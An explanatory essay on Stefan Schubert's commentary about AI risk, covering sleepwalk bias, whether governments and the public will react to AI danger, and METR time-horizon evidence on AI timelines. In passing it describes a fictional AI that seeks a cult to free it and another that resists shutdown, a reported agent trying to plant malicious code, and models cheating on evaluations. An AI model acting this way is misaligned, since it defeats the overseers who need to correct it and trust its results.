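# Stefan Schubert's online commentary on AI risk

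## Who is Stefan Schubert, and why does he think forecasts of disaster tend to be too gloomy?

Stefan Schubert is a Swedish researcher in psychology and philosophy who comments on the risks of advanced AI, mostly in short online pieces. He works within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. One of his recurring claims about AI draws on an idea he published in 2016, that people who forecast disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them.

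Schubert earned his doctorate at Lund University, according to an author note at The Portobello Bookshop, and then held a postdoctoral post in philosophy at the London School of Economics (LSE). He also founded the Swedish Network for Evidence-Based Policy and, according to an older effective altruism biography, developed ways of checking the arguments in opinion pieces and political debates. He then spent time at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had moved to a moral psychology laboratory at Oxford by the time the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released its interview *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules*. He later returned to LSE, and his Institute for Futures Studies profile lists his employer as Effective Altruism Sverige, the movement's Swedish organisation. With the psychologist Lucius Caviola he wrote *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (2024), an open-access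 book from Oxford University Press. Schubert and Caviola examine why donors give billions each year to charities that achieve a fraction of what the best ones do. They look for the answer in people's preferences, norms and beliefs, and discuss how information, incentives and a change of values might shift them.

Schubert posts on X as @StefanFSchubert, on the Effective Altruism Forum, and in a newsletter called The Update, which the directory Reletter lists under the tagline "News that shifts your beliefs". His list of forum posts has sixteen entries from 2015 to 2023, several of them links to work published elsewhere, while his profile at one point showed 687 comments, many only a sentence or two long. In one comment he refers readers to his own X post for the point he wants them to discuss. He published brief essays on how to reason on an earlier Substack in 2023 and 2024, and complained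 there that people underrate the basic legwork of good thinking. His short pieces often give a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, so his few longer texts are important for understanding what he thinks and why.

One of the longer texts, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), reports experiments adapted from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, but only the second involves the loss of humanity's future. In a British sample of 1,251 people, 23% of those who answered the plain version chose the second difference.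 The share was 44% when the victims were zebras, 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, 50% when the text reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and 77% when survivors went on to a utopian future. In an American sample of 855, the share was 19% for the plain version and 67% for the utopian one, though the effect of sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who named reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential) as their most important cause, 24 of 28 chose the second difference without any prompting. The researchers concluded that most people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the lost future, but cautioned that these answers may not reflect anyone's considered view.

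That study concerns how much people would mind extinction. Three years earlier, Schubert had taken up the separate question of how well people predict what others will do to prevent a catastrophe.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), a short post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, Schubert argues that forecasters tend to underestimate how far people will act to avert a disaster they can see coming. He calls this sleepwalk bias, because the forecasters assume that everyone will sleepwalk into the disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would not act to avert a bloody revolution, predictions of environmental disasters and crippling resource shortages, and the fear in the late 1990s that computers would break down when the year changed to 2000 (Y2K). Schubert writes that in most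 or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened, but determined and ingenious people prevented it.

Schubert proposes two causes. The first is that people can easily extend a trend line, but working out how others will respond to the trend, and how much their responses will change it, takes complicated reasoning. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction, in Schubert's sense, is what the speaker would bet on, all things considered, while a warning describes what will happen unless people act. "The reservoir will be dry by August" could be either, and a listener who mistakes the warning for a prediction will think the speaker is much more pessimistic than they are. Schubert thinks speakers also mix the two themselves, which makes their statements look too pessimistic when scored as predictions.

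Schubert also sees some merit in gloomy forecasts. A warning that disaster will come if nobody acts may have little effect, because everyone expects somebody to act. A flat statement that disaster is probable is more alarming. If it alarms people enough, they act and prevent the disaster, which makes the prediction self-defeating. He suggests that this may be why people predict disasters instead of just warning of them.

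Schubert offered no data for his claim that predictions move people more than warnings do, and later survey work gives it uncertain support. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. In one of their surveys, the median respondent thought the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention should be society's highest priority. Although these answers imply that a higher forecast would change people's priorities, an experiment with 1,000 Americans gives reason for doubt. The researchers lowered the threshold from a median of 20% to 9.5%, but participants still gave extinction about the same priority against healthcare, education and other needs. The experiment didn't compare warnings with predictions, so it doesn't test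 Schubert's idea directly, but it suggests that stated probabilities influence priorities less than his idea requires.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how far apart a warning and a prediction can be. Suppose that a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody acts, that there is a 60% chance of adequate action, and that adequate action removes the danger completely. The disaster then happens only if adequate action fails to come and the danger proves real:

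overall chance = (100% − 60%) × 50% = 20%

An accurate warning gives the 50% chance of disaster if people don't take adequate action, while an accurate prediction gives the overall chance of 20%. A forecaster with sleepwalk bias may agree with the warning but put the chance of adequate action at only 20%. Their prediction is then 80% × 50% = 40%, twice the correct figure.

In the example so far, the forecast has had no effect on events. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of adequate action starts at 50% and rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the forecast the public hears.

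| Published forecast | Chance of adequate action | Resulting chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 15% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 2% | 51% | 24.5% |

Publishing the 40% forecast makes it too high, and publishing the 2% forecast makes it too low, but the 20% forecast stays accurate after publication. A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's post, explained why such a stable number usually exists. If the true probability changes smoothly with the published one, the two must be equal at some point. Finding that point is harder, because the forecaster has to know how people will respond, and Schubert thinks forecasters misjudge this.

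The essay recommends avoiding this problem by publishing conditional predictions. For example, a forecaster could say that the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody acts and close to zero if people act adequately. Such a forecast warns people while remaining accurate, and it shows decision-makers how much their choices matter. The essay also suggests that people disagree widely about AI risk partly because they make different unstated assumptions about how companies and governments will respond.

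In the table, the disaster fails to arrive 85% of the time after the 40% forecast. Someone who sees only that nothing happened can't tell whether the forecaster underestimated the public or spurred it to act. Y2K could therefore equally be an example of biased forecasting or of a successful warning.

### Objections and replies

A commenter under the 2016 post compared Schubert's idea with a "law" proposed by Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Adams's examples were mass famine, global nuclear war, the end of oil and the American debt. According to a LessWrong review of his book *How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big*, he also drew a comforting conclusion about AI from this law. Schubert replied that Adams was making an overall judgment, whereas sleepwalk bias is a pro tanto consideration,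 meaning one that carries some weight but that others may outweigh. It suggests that people are too pessimistic about future disasters, "perhaps especially slow-moving ones", but stronger considerations might point the other way, in which case people would on balance be too optimistic about existential risk. Schubert thought that researchers who work on existential risk probably share a common bias, but that they have considered these questions at length and may have overcome it or even overcorrected.

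Another commenter listed examples of what he called anti-sleepwalk bias. Europe's diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War, Hitler's generals could have objected to the invasion of the Soviet Union, and the *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, which was enough time to fill the lifeboats. Before 2008, traders trusted the monetary authorities to prevent a crisis. Schubert asked whether these were just cases of sleepwalking or whether people had wrongly predicted that somebody would act. Only the latter would show a bias opposite to the one he describes. He claimed that people on average overestimate how often sleepwalking happens, not that it never happens.

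The reply is sound, but it makes his own claim harder to establish. A claim about averages requires a count of forecasts against outcomes, and the post has only a handful of well-known examples. One commenter made this point and asked for a representative sample of predictions and warnings, while admitting that it would be hard to collect. Remembered cases are a poor substitute because a failed prophecy of doom makes a good story, while a correct one tends to be overshadowed by the disaster itself. A correct prediction of human extinction could never be added to the list, since nobody would be left to record it.

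It is also unclear what the famous examples show. One reader suspected that many of the disasters on Adams's list were media scares. If the danger was never real, the forecasters misjudged it, and human ingenuity doesn't explain why the disaster didn't happen. Another reader pointed out that Malthus had described what would happen if population grew without limit. In Schubert's terms, Malthus gave a warning that later generations judged as a prediction.

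Climate change divided the commenters most. One cited it as a disaster that arrived despite the warnings, and another questioned whether it had arrived and was told that it is under way. Research on slow threats lends some support to the pessimists. *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy* (Olson and Rejeski, 2018) argues that most environmental problems consist of small, hardly noticeable changes that add up over time. According to a Wilson Center report on the same subject, people seldom act on such problems even when the problems get attention, because human brains are poorly equipped to respond to large, slow-moving threats. This is close to the reverse of Adams's law, and it casts doubt on Schubert's aside about slow disasters, because a slow disaster gives people more time to act but also alarms them less, which makes them less likely to use that time.

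Another objection is that people who hear that humanity usually rises to the occasion may leave the work to others, as in the bottom row of the table, where the reassuring forecast leads to the highest risk. The commenter said the traders of 2008 similarly took risks because they expected the authorities to handle any crisis. Schubert acknowledged this danger in the post. He wrote that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones can, and that it would be dangerous to use sleepwalk bias as an excuse for reducing efforts against existential risk, given the stakes and how few people work on it.

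The comments led him to extend the post on 24 April 2016 with a list of conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- People cannot easily observe it or tell whether it will come. He named the financial crisis here and, with a "possibly", artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most kinds of work).
- People can see it, but it does not trouble them, voters above all, enough to displace more immediate concerns, as with climate change.
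- Conflict stands in the way, as in 1914, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost, as with climate change again.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

He guessed that forecasters distinguish too little between cases that meet these conditions and cases that do not. They expect a similar amount of sleepwalking in every case, so they overestimate it in most and underestimate it in some. He concluded that researchers should model the likely response to each existential risk separately. There is reason for caution about AI, since he listed it among the dangers that he thought people might fail to see in time.

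## Will the public and governments act on AI danger in time?

Schubert discussed how people would respond to dangerous AI in his reply to *The next decades might be wild* (2022), a fictional forecast by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. The story describes the world Hobbhahn would expect if the computing power for transformative AI became available around 2036. Hobbhahn had little confidence in the details and wrote it partly to make himself think through AI progress step by step.

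In *The next decades might be wild*, AI incidents become serious in the 2030s. Hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it, and somebody uses it to make a pathogen, which they release at Dubai airport. The pathogen kills about 1,000 people before it dies out, though a slightly different one could have killed up to two billion. No major legislation follows, and people forget the incident within a week. An AI assistant then tries to recruit isolated people who live near its data centre into a cult that will free it, and a medical AI resists shutdown until people destroy the whole facility. Hobbhahn writes that the public worries about such events but forgets them as quickly as an oil spill or a crypto scam.

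Schubert thought people would be far more alarmed than this. An oil spill is a familiar kind of accident and doesn't normally make people fear a wave of further spills, whereas the harm in Hobbhahn's story comes from a new and poorly understood technology that becomes substantially more powerful every year.

In a longer blog post, Schubert added two more disagreements. He thought economic incentives were weaker, and governments stronger, than Hobbhahn assumed, and he didn't accept Hobbhahn's arguments that governments would respond in the wrong way. He pointed out that how much people worry is largely independent of how well governments perform, and that Hobbhahn was pessimistic about both.

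In Hobbhahn's scenario, the public demands regulation of AI companies, much as people demanded regulation of banks after 2008, but the laws governments pass achieve almost nothing. He says this is because AI is hard to define in law, regulators have close ties to the companies, and governments fear losing the revenue. Schubert could therefore be right that the public will become alarmed, even if Hobbhahn is right that governments will achieve little. In April 2023 Hobbhahn added that he now expected many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030, which would leave governments even less time.

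### Barnett's essay and its critics

Two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that events had strengthened Schubert's point. He criticised many stories about AI catastrophe for what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. Besides the order, he cited the British AI safety summit, a congressional hearing, wide media coverage, an open letter calling for a pause, and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI scientists. Because all this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy, he expected regulation to become stricter as AI became more powerful.

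Barnett gave three reasons for this expectation: people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI improves over years rather than overnight, and people naturally care about not being killed by AI. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. These might include tests in simulated environments or a second model that acts as a lie detector.

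Barnett concluded that effective altruists should worry less about whether regulation happens and more about whether it is good. As a cautionary example, he cited a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they infringed no copyright. According to some critics, the law discouraged cryptography research around the world. He therefore preferred careful policy work to broad public campaigns.

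The main objection in the comments was that these policies had not come about by themselves. A LessWrong commenter said that people worried about AI had put a huge amount of work into them, and drew almost the opposite lesson, that those people should do more of what had worked. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Siebe Rozendal argued that years of work within the movement had given the concerns credibility, making it easier for famous scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to study the arguments and speak openly.

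Another commenter suggested looking at places where people concerned about existential risk had less influence. China regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to evaluate their training data and test their models' outputs. The European Union drafted its AI Act before such concerns were widespread. But the Chinese testing standard does not focus on catastrophic risks, and the commenter thought Biden's order would also have focused less on them without pressure from people worried about them. These cases support Barnett's claim that governments regulate AI without such pressure, but they also support his critics, since the pressure seems to have affected which dangers the rules address.

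Barnett replied that he was recommending a shift towards problems that others were unlikely to solve, not complacency. He also saw little value in predicting what would happen without the AI safety community, because it would almost certainly continue to intervene. This second point is less convincing, because his advice depends on such a prediction. Campaigners can safely move to other work only if the policies would keep improving after they left.

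Harrison Durland, another commenter, doubted that talk would lead to action. He wanted case studies of how often a burst of political attention leads to real measures, and feared that governments would delay action on AI, dilute it, or divert it to lesser risks before moving on to the next crisis. Sammy Martin was more hopeful. He thought officials had done nothing because they had not yet understood the evidence, which observers had mistaken for an inability to act. Now that officials understood it, he thought they would act, though not necessarily well.

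### How far governments might go

Schubert's comments from this period are less definite than Barnett's essay. On the forum, a contributor called Linch argued that if AI is as powerful and dangerous as the usual arguments suggest, governments will eventually take an increasing or even dominant role in developing it, because states are usually good at recognising power and threats. Schubert replied that many people in EA and AI risk circles had expected governments to be less involved, and linked to a post he had published on X on 30 October 2023, the day of Biden's order.

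Schubert asked Linch to explain this step, saying he asked out of interest and not because he thought the claim unlikely. He later suggested analysing step by step how governments might get involved, for example whether they would rely on much more regulation, on international treaties with observers, or on nationalising the industry. Linch said he was only sharing his intuitions and offered to work with somebody who knew Washington or American political history. On X in 2023, Schubert described government as the natural democratic process for dealing with AI.

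In a later exchange, Schubert criticised the term "soft nationalisation", which the researcher Deric Cheng used for a range of ways the American government might control AI companies. Schubert thought that some measures, such as government contracts and certain forms of oversight, fell well short of nationalisation. He also warned that people who would accept some monitoring might oppose it under that name. Cheng agreed that the term didn't fit many individual measures, but said it was hard to find one label for the whole range.

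The stronger measures no longer look far-fetched. In mid-2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that senior Trump administration officials had discussed taking government stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had suggested giving up shares voluntarily. These reports support Linch's prediction that states would seek a larger role. But they are little evidence that governments would make AI safer, because a government that owns part of an AI company also profits from its growth.

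### Crying wolf

People who warn of a danger that does not appear can lose credibility, making others less likely to respond to their later warnings. Schubert guessed in a forum comment that this "cry-wolf effect" would be smaller than many fear. He thinks people will look more at how strong AI seems at the time than at whether somebody has warned about it before. He had also suggested on X that people with a history of crying wolf will probably become the experts others consult once the danger appears.

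The forum user MvK replied with two cases. In the first, AI turns out to be harmless for the time being, and those who raised the alarm lose credibility, even if AI becomes dangerous later. In the second, AI is dangerous and the warnings lead people to manage the risk, but because no catastrophe happens, some people still dismiss the warnings as crying wolf. The second case resembles the disputes over Y2K, where success left the public with little evidence of the danger.

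Schubert answered that the first case ignored his argument. If people judge AI by its apparent strength, a false alarm about a weak system should do little to discredit a warning about a strong one. On the second case, he said that a few unfair accusations hardly matter if the risk has been solved for good. MvK accepted this but added two exceptions: the danger might return, or the same people might need their credibility for other problems. The exceptions seem important for AI, because developers release new models every few months, and solving one model's problems does not guarantee that the next is safe.

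Neither of them offered data, but the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that predicted dire outcomes from AI in a 2025 report, provides a small example in Schubert's favour. In July 2026, it proposed slowing AI research and still received prominent coverage. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced it as the group behind that report. However, its warnings had not yet clearly failed, so the example shows only that an early warning can bring its authors attention.

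### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The events of 2025 were a setback for Barnett's forecast that governments would tighten their policies as AI became more capable. AI became much more capable, yet several governments loosened their policies. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January. Jedidiah Bracy's *AI risks are here* describes how the Trump administration tried to curb both federal and state regulation of AI while the EU introduced reforms to its own rules. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force wrote that only four of its thirty members focused on safety.

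When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, some Republicans became uneasy about the risks, as Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* reported at the time. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

By 2026, Bracy saw signs that the "regulatory winter" was ending and that governments were paying more attention to concrete dangers, particularly in cybersecurity. Trump signed an order that set up voluntary evaluations of the most advanced models and gave the government early access to them. Europe moved less clearly in this direction. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a critic of the AI Act described the EU's June 2026 changes as largely cosmetic and said they mainly bought Brussels time.

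Real incidents a little like those in Hobbhahn's story also occurred in the summer of 2026. According to *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an Oman Observer opinion piece by a former counterterrorism and cyberdefence specialist, advanced AI systems had taken several actions their developers did not intend. In one case, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software. The writer feared that people would again take the warning signs seriously only after a catastrophe, as they did with the attacks of 11 September 2001.

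People inside AI companies have also pressed for action. In the Right to Warn letter, current and former employees of AI companies asked for protection when they raise safety concerns. Schubert treated the letter as a warning sign in June 2024. In 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, as Transformer reported. That year, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies also asked the American government, in a signed statement, to help them slow AI progress.

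The renewed attention of 2026 fits Schubert's expectation somewhat better than Hobbhahn's picture of a public that moves on within days. But the incidents were far milder than a pathogen that kills 1,000 people, so they don't directly test what Schubert said about such an event. Much of the pressure also came from companies and employees who know the technology well, and their conduct is weak evidence about the general public.

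### Reacting and reacting enough

Even a sincere reaction can be much smaller than the danger requires. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, Axios reported. Trump's order relied on voluntary evaluations, and Anthropic called only for the option to slow down. Anyone who thinks the world needs until 2040 will consider these steps far too small.

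The following example uses invented numbers to separate the chance that society reacts strongly from the chance that a strong reaction is adequate. As in the earlier example, the chance of disaster is 50% without adequate action and zero with it.

| Chance of a strong reaction | Chance that a strong reaction is adequate | Resulting chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 27.5% |
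| 50% | 10% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 45.5% |

Someone who accepts Schubert's argument and raises their estimate of the chance of a strong reaction from 50% to 90% should become much more hopeful if half of such reactions are adequate. If only one in ten is adequate, the same change lowers their estimate of the risk by just two percentage points.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban on developing one. Yudkowsky has long doubted that any event will convince everyone of the danger. He criticised forecasts of such an event in 2013, and in 2017 he argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no event after which everyone knows that it is time to act and that others will approve.

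Barnett thought this view came from an outdated picture in which a small team suddenly builds a powerful AI in a basement. Today's AI companies are large and visible, which he thought gave society time to notice the danger. One of his critics answered that the basement picture was meant to show how few insights might be needed, not who would have them. Another pointed out that once AI can improve itself, the last stage could still be too fast for regulators, even if the public is well aware of the danger by then. Schubert had made a similar exception in 2016 for catastrophes that arrive too fast for anyone to react.

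The two sides disagree even more about how hard it is to make AI safe. A critic who saw the policies of 2023 as only slightly encouraging said that almost nothing short of a halt would reassure him, because nobody understands AI systems the way engineers normally understand dangerous machines. Barnett acknowledged that his disagreement with people who want a pause was often about this difficulty and not about how society would respond. The responses of 2026 are a promising start if ordinary regulation is enough, but they hardly change the outlook if only a halt will do.

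Some people also doubt that warning shots, meaning visible but limited incidents that alarm people enough to change policy or behaviour, will keep working. The essay *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* says that its author once assumed an alarming incident would make politicians act, but then began to wonder whether societies can still heed such warnings. One reason is that a worsening information environment makes it harder for people to agree on what has happened. Schubert's argument assumes that people will recognise an incident as the work of a new and growing technology. If half of the public thinks the incident was a hoax or blames a political opponent, the technology's novelty may not alarm them.

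### What follows for effective altruists

Schubert has said fairly little about what effective altruists should do if society reacts strongly. In a discussion about gaps in the movement, he objected to the advice to assume by default that nobody else will step up, saying that well-placed people often do. Another forum user read the advice as an observation that other members tend not to step up in practice. Schubert was not talking about AI there, but the exchange and Barnett's essay both raise the question of how much others will do on their own.

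His view implies that estimates of AI risk should explicitly include the social response. A commenter on Barnett's essay complained that some prominent forecasting models left out political action entirely. His view also implies that concern about AI can influence policy without making it voters' top priority, as Barnett noted when a critic predicted that fewer than 10% of Americans would call AI the most important issue in 2028. The experiment by Coleman and colleagues suggested that such concern doesn't automatically change people's priorities.

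Policy momentum calls for more caution than Barnett showed in 2023. His leading example, Biden's order, lasted less than fifteen months. Effective altruists who had followed his advice to leave advocacy for more specialised work would have been poorly placed to defend it. But the 99–1 vote shows that support can come from unexpected places, and a movement that assumes nobody else cares may overlook such allies.

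Campaigners and commentators also disagree about how blunt the demands should be. Barnett feared that broad campaigns would produce hasty rules with high costs. Aaron Regunberg, quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, argues that a moratorium is "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control of AI, because companies are building data centres faster than anyone can write a full set of rules. Schubert expects people to react strongly, which doesn't settle this dispute, but his criticism of the term "soft nationalisation" suggests that campaigners should avoid language that makes modest measures sound extreme.

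## What does he count as good evidence on when human-level AI will arrive?

Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that the most solid evidence now counts against very long AI timelines, meaning estimates that AI will take many decades to match human abilities across most work. He concludes that people can no longer dismiss human-level AI within a few decades as armchair speculation, as many have long done. He published the essay in his newsletter and linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 May 2026.

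The sceptics he has in mind appeal to epistemic conservatism, which means grounding beliefs in solid evidence, such as clear trends, and distrusting long speculative arguments. Schubert shares some of this conservatism and accepts that it might have favoured long timelines five or ten years ago. AI progress has no natural measure like the temperature that climate scientists track, so forecasters often relied on intuition. He considers how far four kinds of evidence have changed this: a comparison with the brain, tests of what AI can do, the revenue of AI companies, and surveys of experts.

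### Bio Anchors

In her 2020 report Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra used the computing power of the human brain to estimate how much would be needed to train transformative AI, and projected when such training would become feasible. Her median date was about 2052.

Schubert calls this an impressive effort that drew on real trends, but he thinks it depends too much on theory to satisfy a conservative. It is far from obvious that the amount of computing a brain does is a good guide to how much an AI needs in training. The forecasts also varied by several decades depending on whether training was compared to one person's lifetime of learning, the evolution of human intelligence, or another biological process. A sceptic who rejects the method also can't cite its date of 2052 as a reason to expect a long wait.

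### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes a more direct approach. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

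chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the AI's time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

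Schubert thinks this method involves fewer contestable assumptions than Bio Anchors, because METR looks at what AI can do rather than what goes into building it. By his account, the horizon was doubling every three months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, gives a similar rate of about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate was seven months.

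Schubert acknowledges, as does METR, that METR's tasks are unusually well defined and may not represent the messier work of real jobs. METR's human testers know as little about each project as a new employee would, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

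The forum user Yarrow Bouchard considered the graph much weaker evidence than Schubert did. Bouchard cited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who called it "misguided" to predict future AI from the graph, and the research writer Nathan Witkin, who said the graph should not change anyone's views at all. Another user, Matrice Jacobine, replied that other organisations had found a doubling time of about four months on very different tasks. Bouchard objected that one of these groups had copied METR's method, and that another, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had used only tasks whose prompts contained all the necessary information. Jacobine answered that the first group had still used different tasks and different human testers.

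The replications make it unlikely that the trend comes from METR's choice of tasks or testers. They are weaker evidence that the trend holds for messy work, because a task with everything in the prompt is also tidier than most jobs.

Statistical work from later in 2026 suggests that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for errors in the human completion times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and finds that tasks of between two and thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement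 than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This means some past growth took less improvement than it seemed to, but outside the two-to-thirty-minute range each doubling adds a fairly constant amount of difficulty. Witkin's advice to ignore the graph altogether therefore seems too strong.

### From a working week to a working month

Schubert wrote that if the trend continued, AI could be doing tasks that take humans a month "within a few years". The commenter Josh Thorsteinson pointed out that Schubert's figures implied a much earlier date. METR had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times as long, and a tenfold rise takes only ten months if the horizon doubles every three months.

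METR published new measurements in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe as harder to make than before. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Taking a week as 40 hours gives a new estimate:

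number of doublings = log₂(160 / 40) = 2

time needed = 2 × 3.6 months = 7.2 months

Counting from the November report, AI would reach a month-long horizon around the end of June 2027. This assumes that the pace holds, that 40 hours is an accurate 50% horizon, and that the month-long tasks are as tidy as the shorter ones. Other starting points and growth rates change the date by months, not decades:

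| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time until a 160-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 3 months (Schubert's figure) | 6 months |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months (November report) | 7.2 months |
| 40 hours | 7 months (METR's earlier estimate) | 14 months |
| 17.4 hours (2.3 times lower) | 3.6 months | 11.5 months |

The starting horizon is the least certain number in the calculation. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. Models also sometimes cheat. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got about 11 hours counting cheating as failure, 71 hours leaving out those attempts, and more than 270 hours counting them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

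A model with a month-long horizon would also fall well short of human-level AI, since it would still fail half of month-long tasks, and nearly all of METR's tasks involve computing. Thorsteinson mentioned that GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved an open mathematical problem that would take an expert an estimated one to three months. But one such success doesn't establish a month-long horizon, which would require the model to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length.

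### Revenue

Schubert thinks the money people pay for AI is even better evidence than METR's tests, because it takes less theory to interpret. In his view, plausible extrapolations of revenue suggest AI will become a large share of the economy within a decade. Some sceptics call the growth hype. He replies that claims of a bubble are more convincing when applied to investments and valuations than to what customers buy. He says a conservative shouldn't assume that people who use AI every day are mistaken about its value.

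The commenter JoshYou described how unusual Anthropic's revenue growth was. A projection for OpenAI from late 2025 had assumed that its growth would slow as it got bigger, since the growth rates of fast-growing software companies tend to fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. Anthropic's growth instead sped up. Its revenue grew by around 800% in 2025, then tripled in a single quarter of 2026, and was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year by early May. JoshYou expected a slowdown within months, but thought that growth would still exceed 100% a year afterwards. In JoshYou's view, this showed that language models would be a bigger technology than the internet or smartphones, barring a catastrophe or a worldwide ban, though it didn't prove that transformative AI was imminent.

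By a rough calculation, AI will stay a small part of the world economy only if its growth slows a lot. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and a tenth of that is about 270 times Anthropic's revenue in May. Anthropic alone would reach that level in about eight years if it grew 100% a year, and in about fourteen if it grew 50%. It would take fifty years if growth averaged only 12%. Companies do slow down that much, but a sceptic has to explain why Anthropic would do so soon.

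Bouchard thought such extrapolation worthless without an explanation of what causes the growth. A car that keeps accelerating would eventually exceed the speed of light, but nobody predicts this, because people understand what will stop it. Software companies and Tesla also grew very fast for a few years, and extrapolating that growth would have implied that they would take over the whole world economy. Bouchard added that narrow AI products could earn a great deal without leading to human-level AI. Another commenter, Craig Green, agreed that technical obstacles might delay human-level AI while existing systems drive rapid economic growth. He also warned that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate their annual revenue differently.

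Schubert's reply about hype doesn't address the point about narrow products. A coding assistant may be worth what customers pay for it even if it can never run a company. Revenue is strong evidence that AI will matter economically, but weaker evidence that it will match people across most work. This distinction matters more when revenue is $45 billion than when it is $12 trillion, because it is hard to see how AI could earn the equivalent of a tenth of world output without doing a large share of the world's work.

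### Expert surveys

In January 2024, Schubert posted about a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. He noted that their timelines had become shorter, that they disagreed widely, and that their answers were inconsistent. The respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey. But when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. These answers date from 2023 and are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

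In the 2026 essay, Schubert discusses a recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that seems to conflict with his view. The institute asked economists to imagine very rapid progress, so that by 2030 AI would be better than the best people at research, programming and leadership, win prizes for its creative work, and be able to do almost any physical task. Even so, they expected annual economic growth of just 3.5% by 2050. They also expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force, compared with 61% today. The AI experts in the survey predicted larger effects but also thought that most people would still be working.

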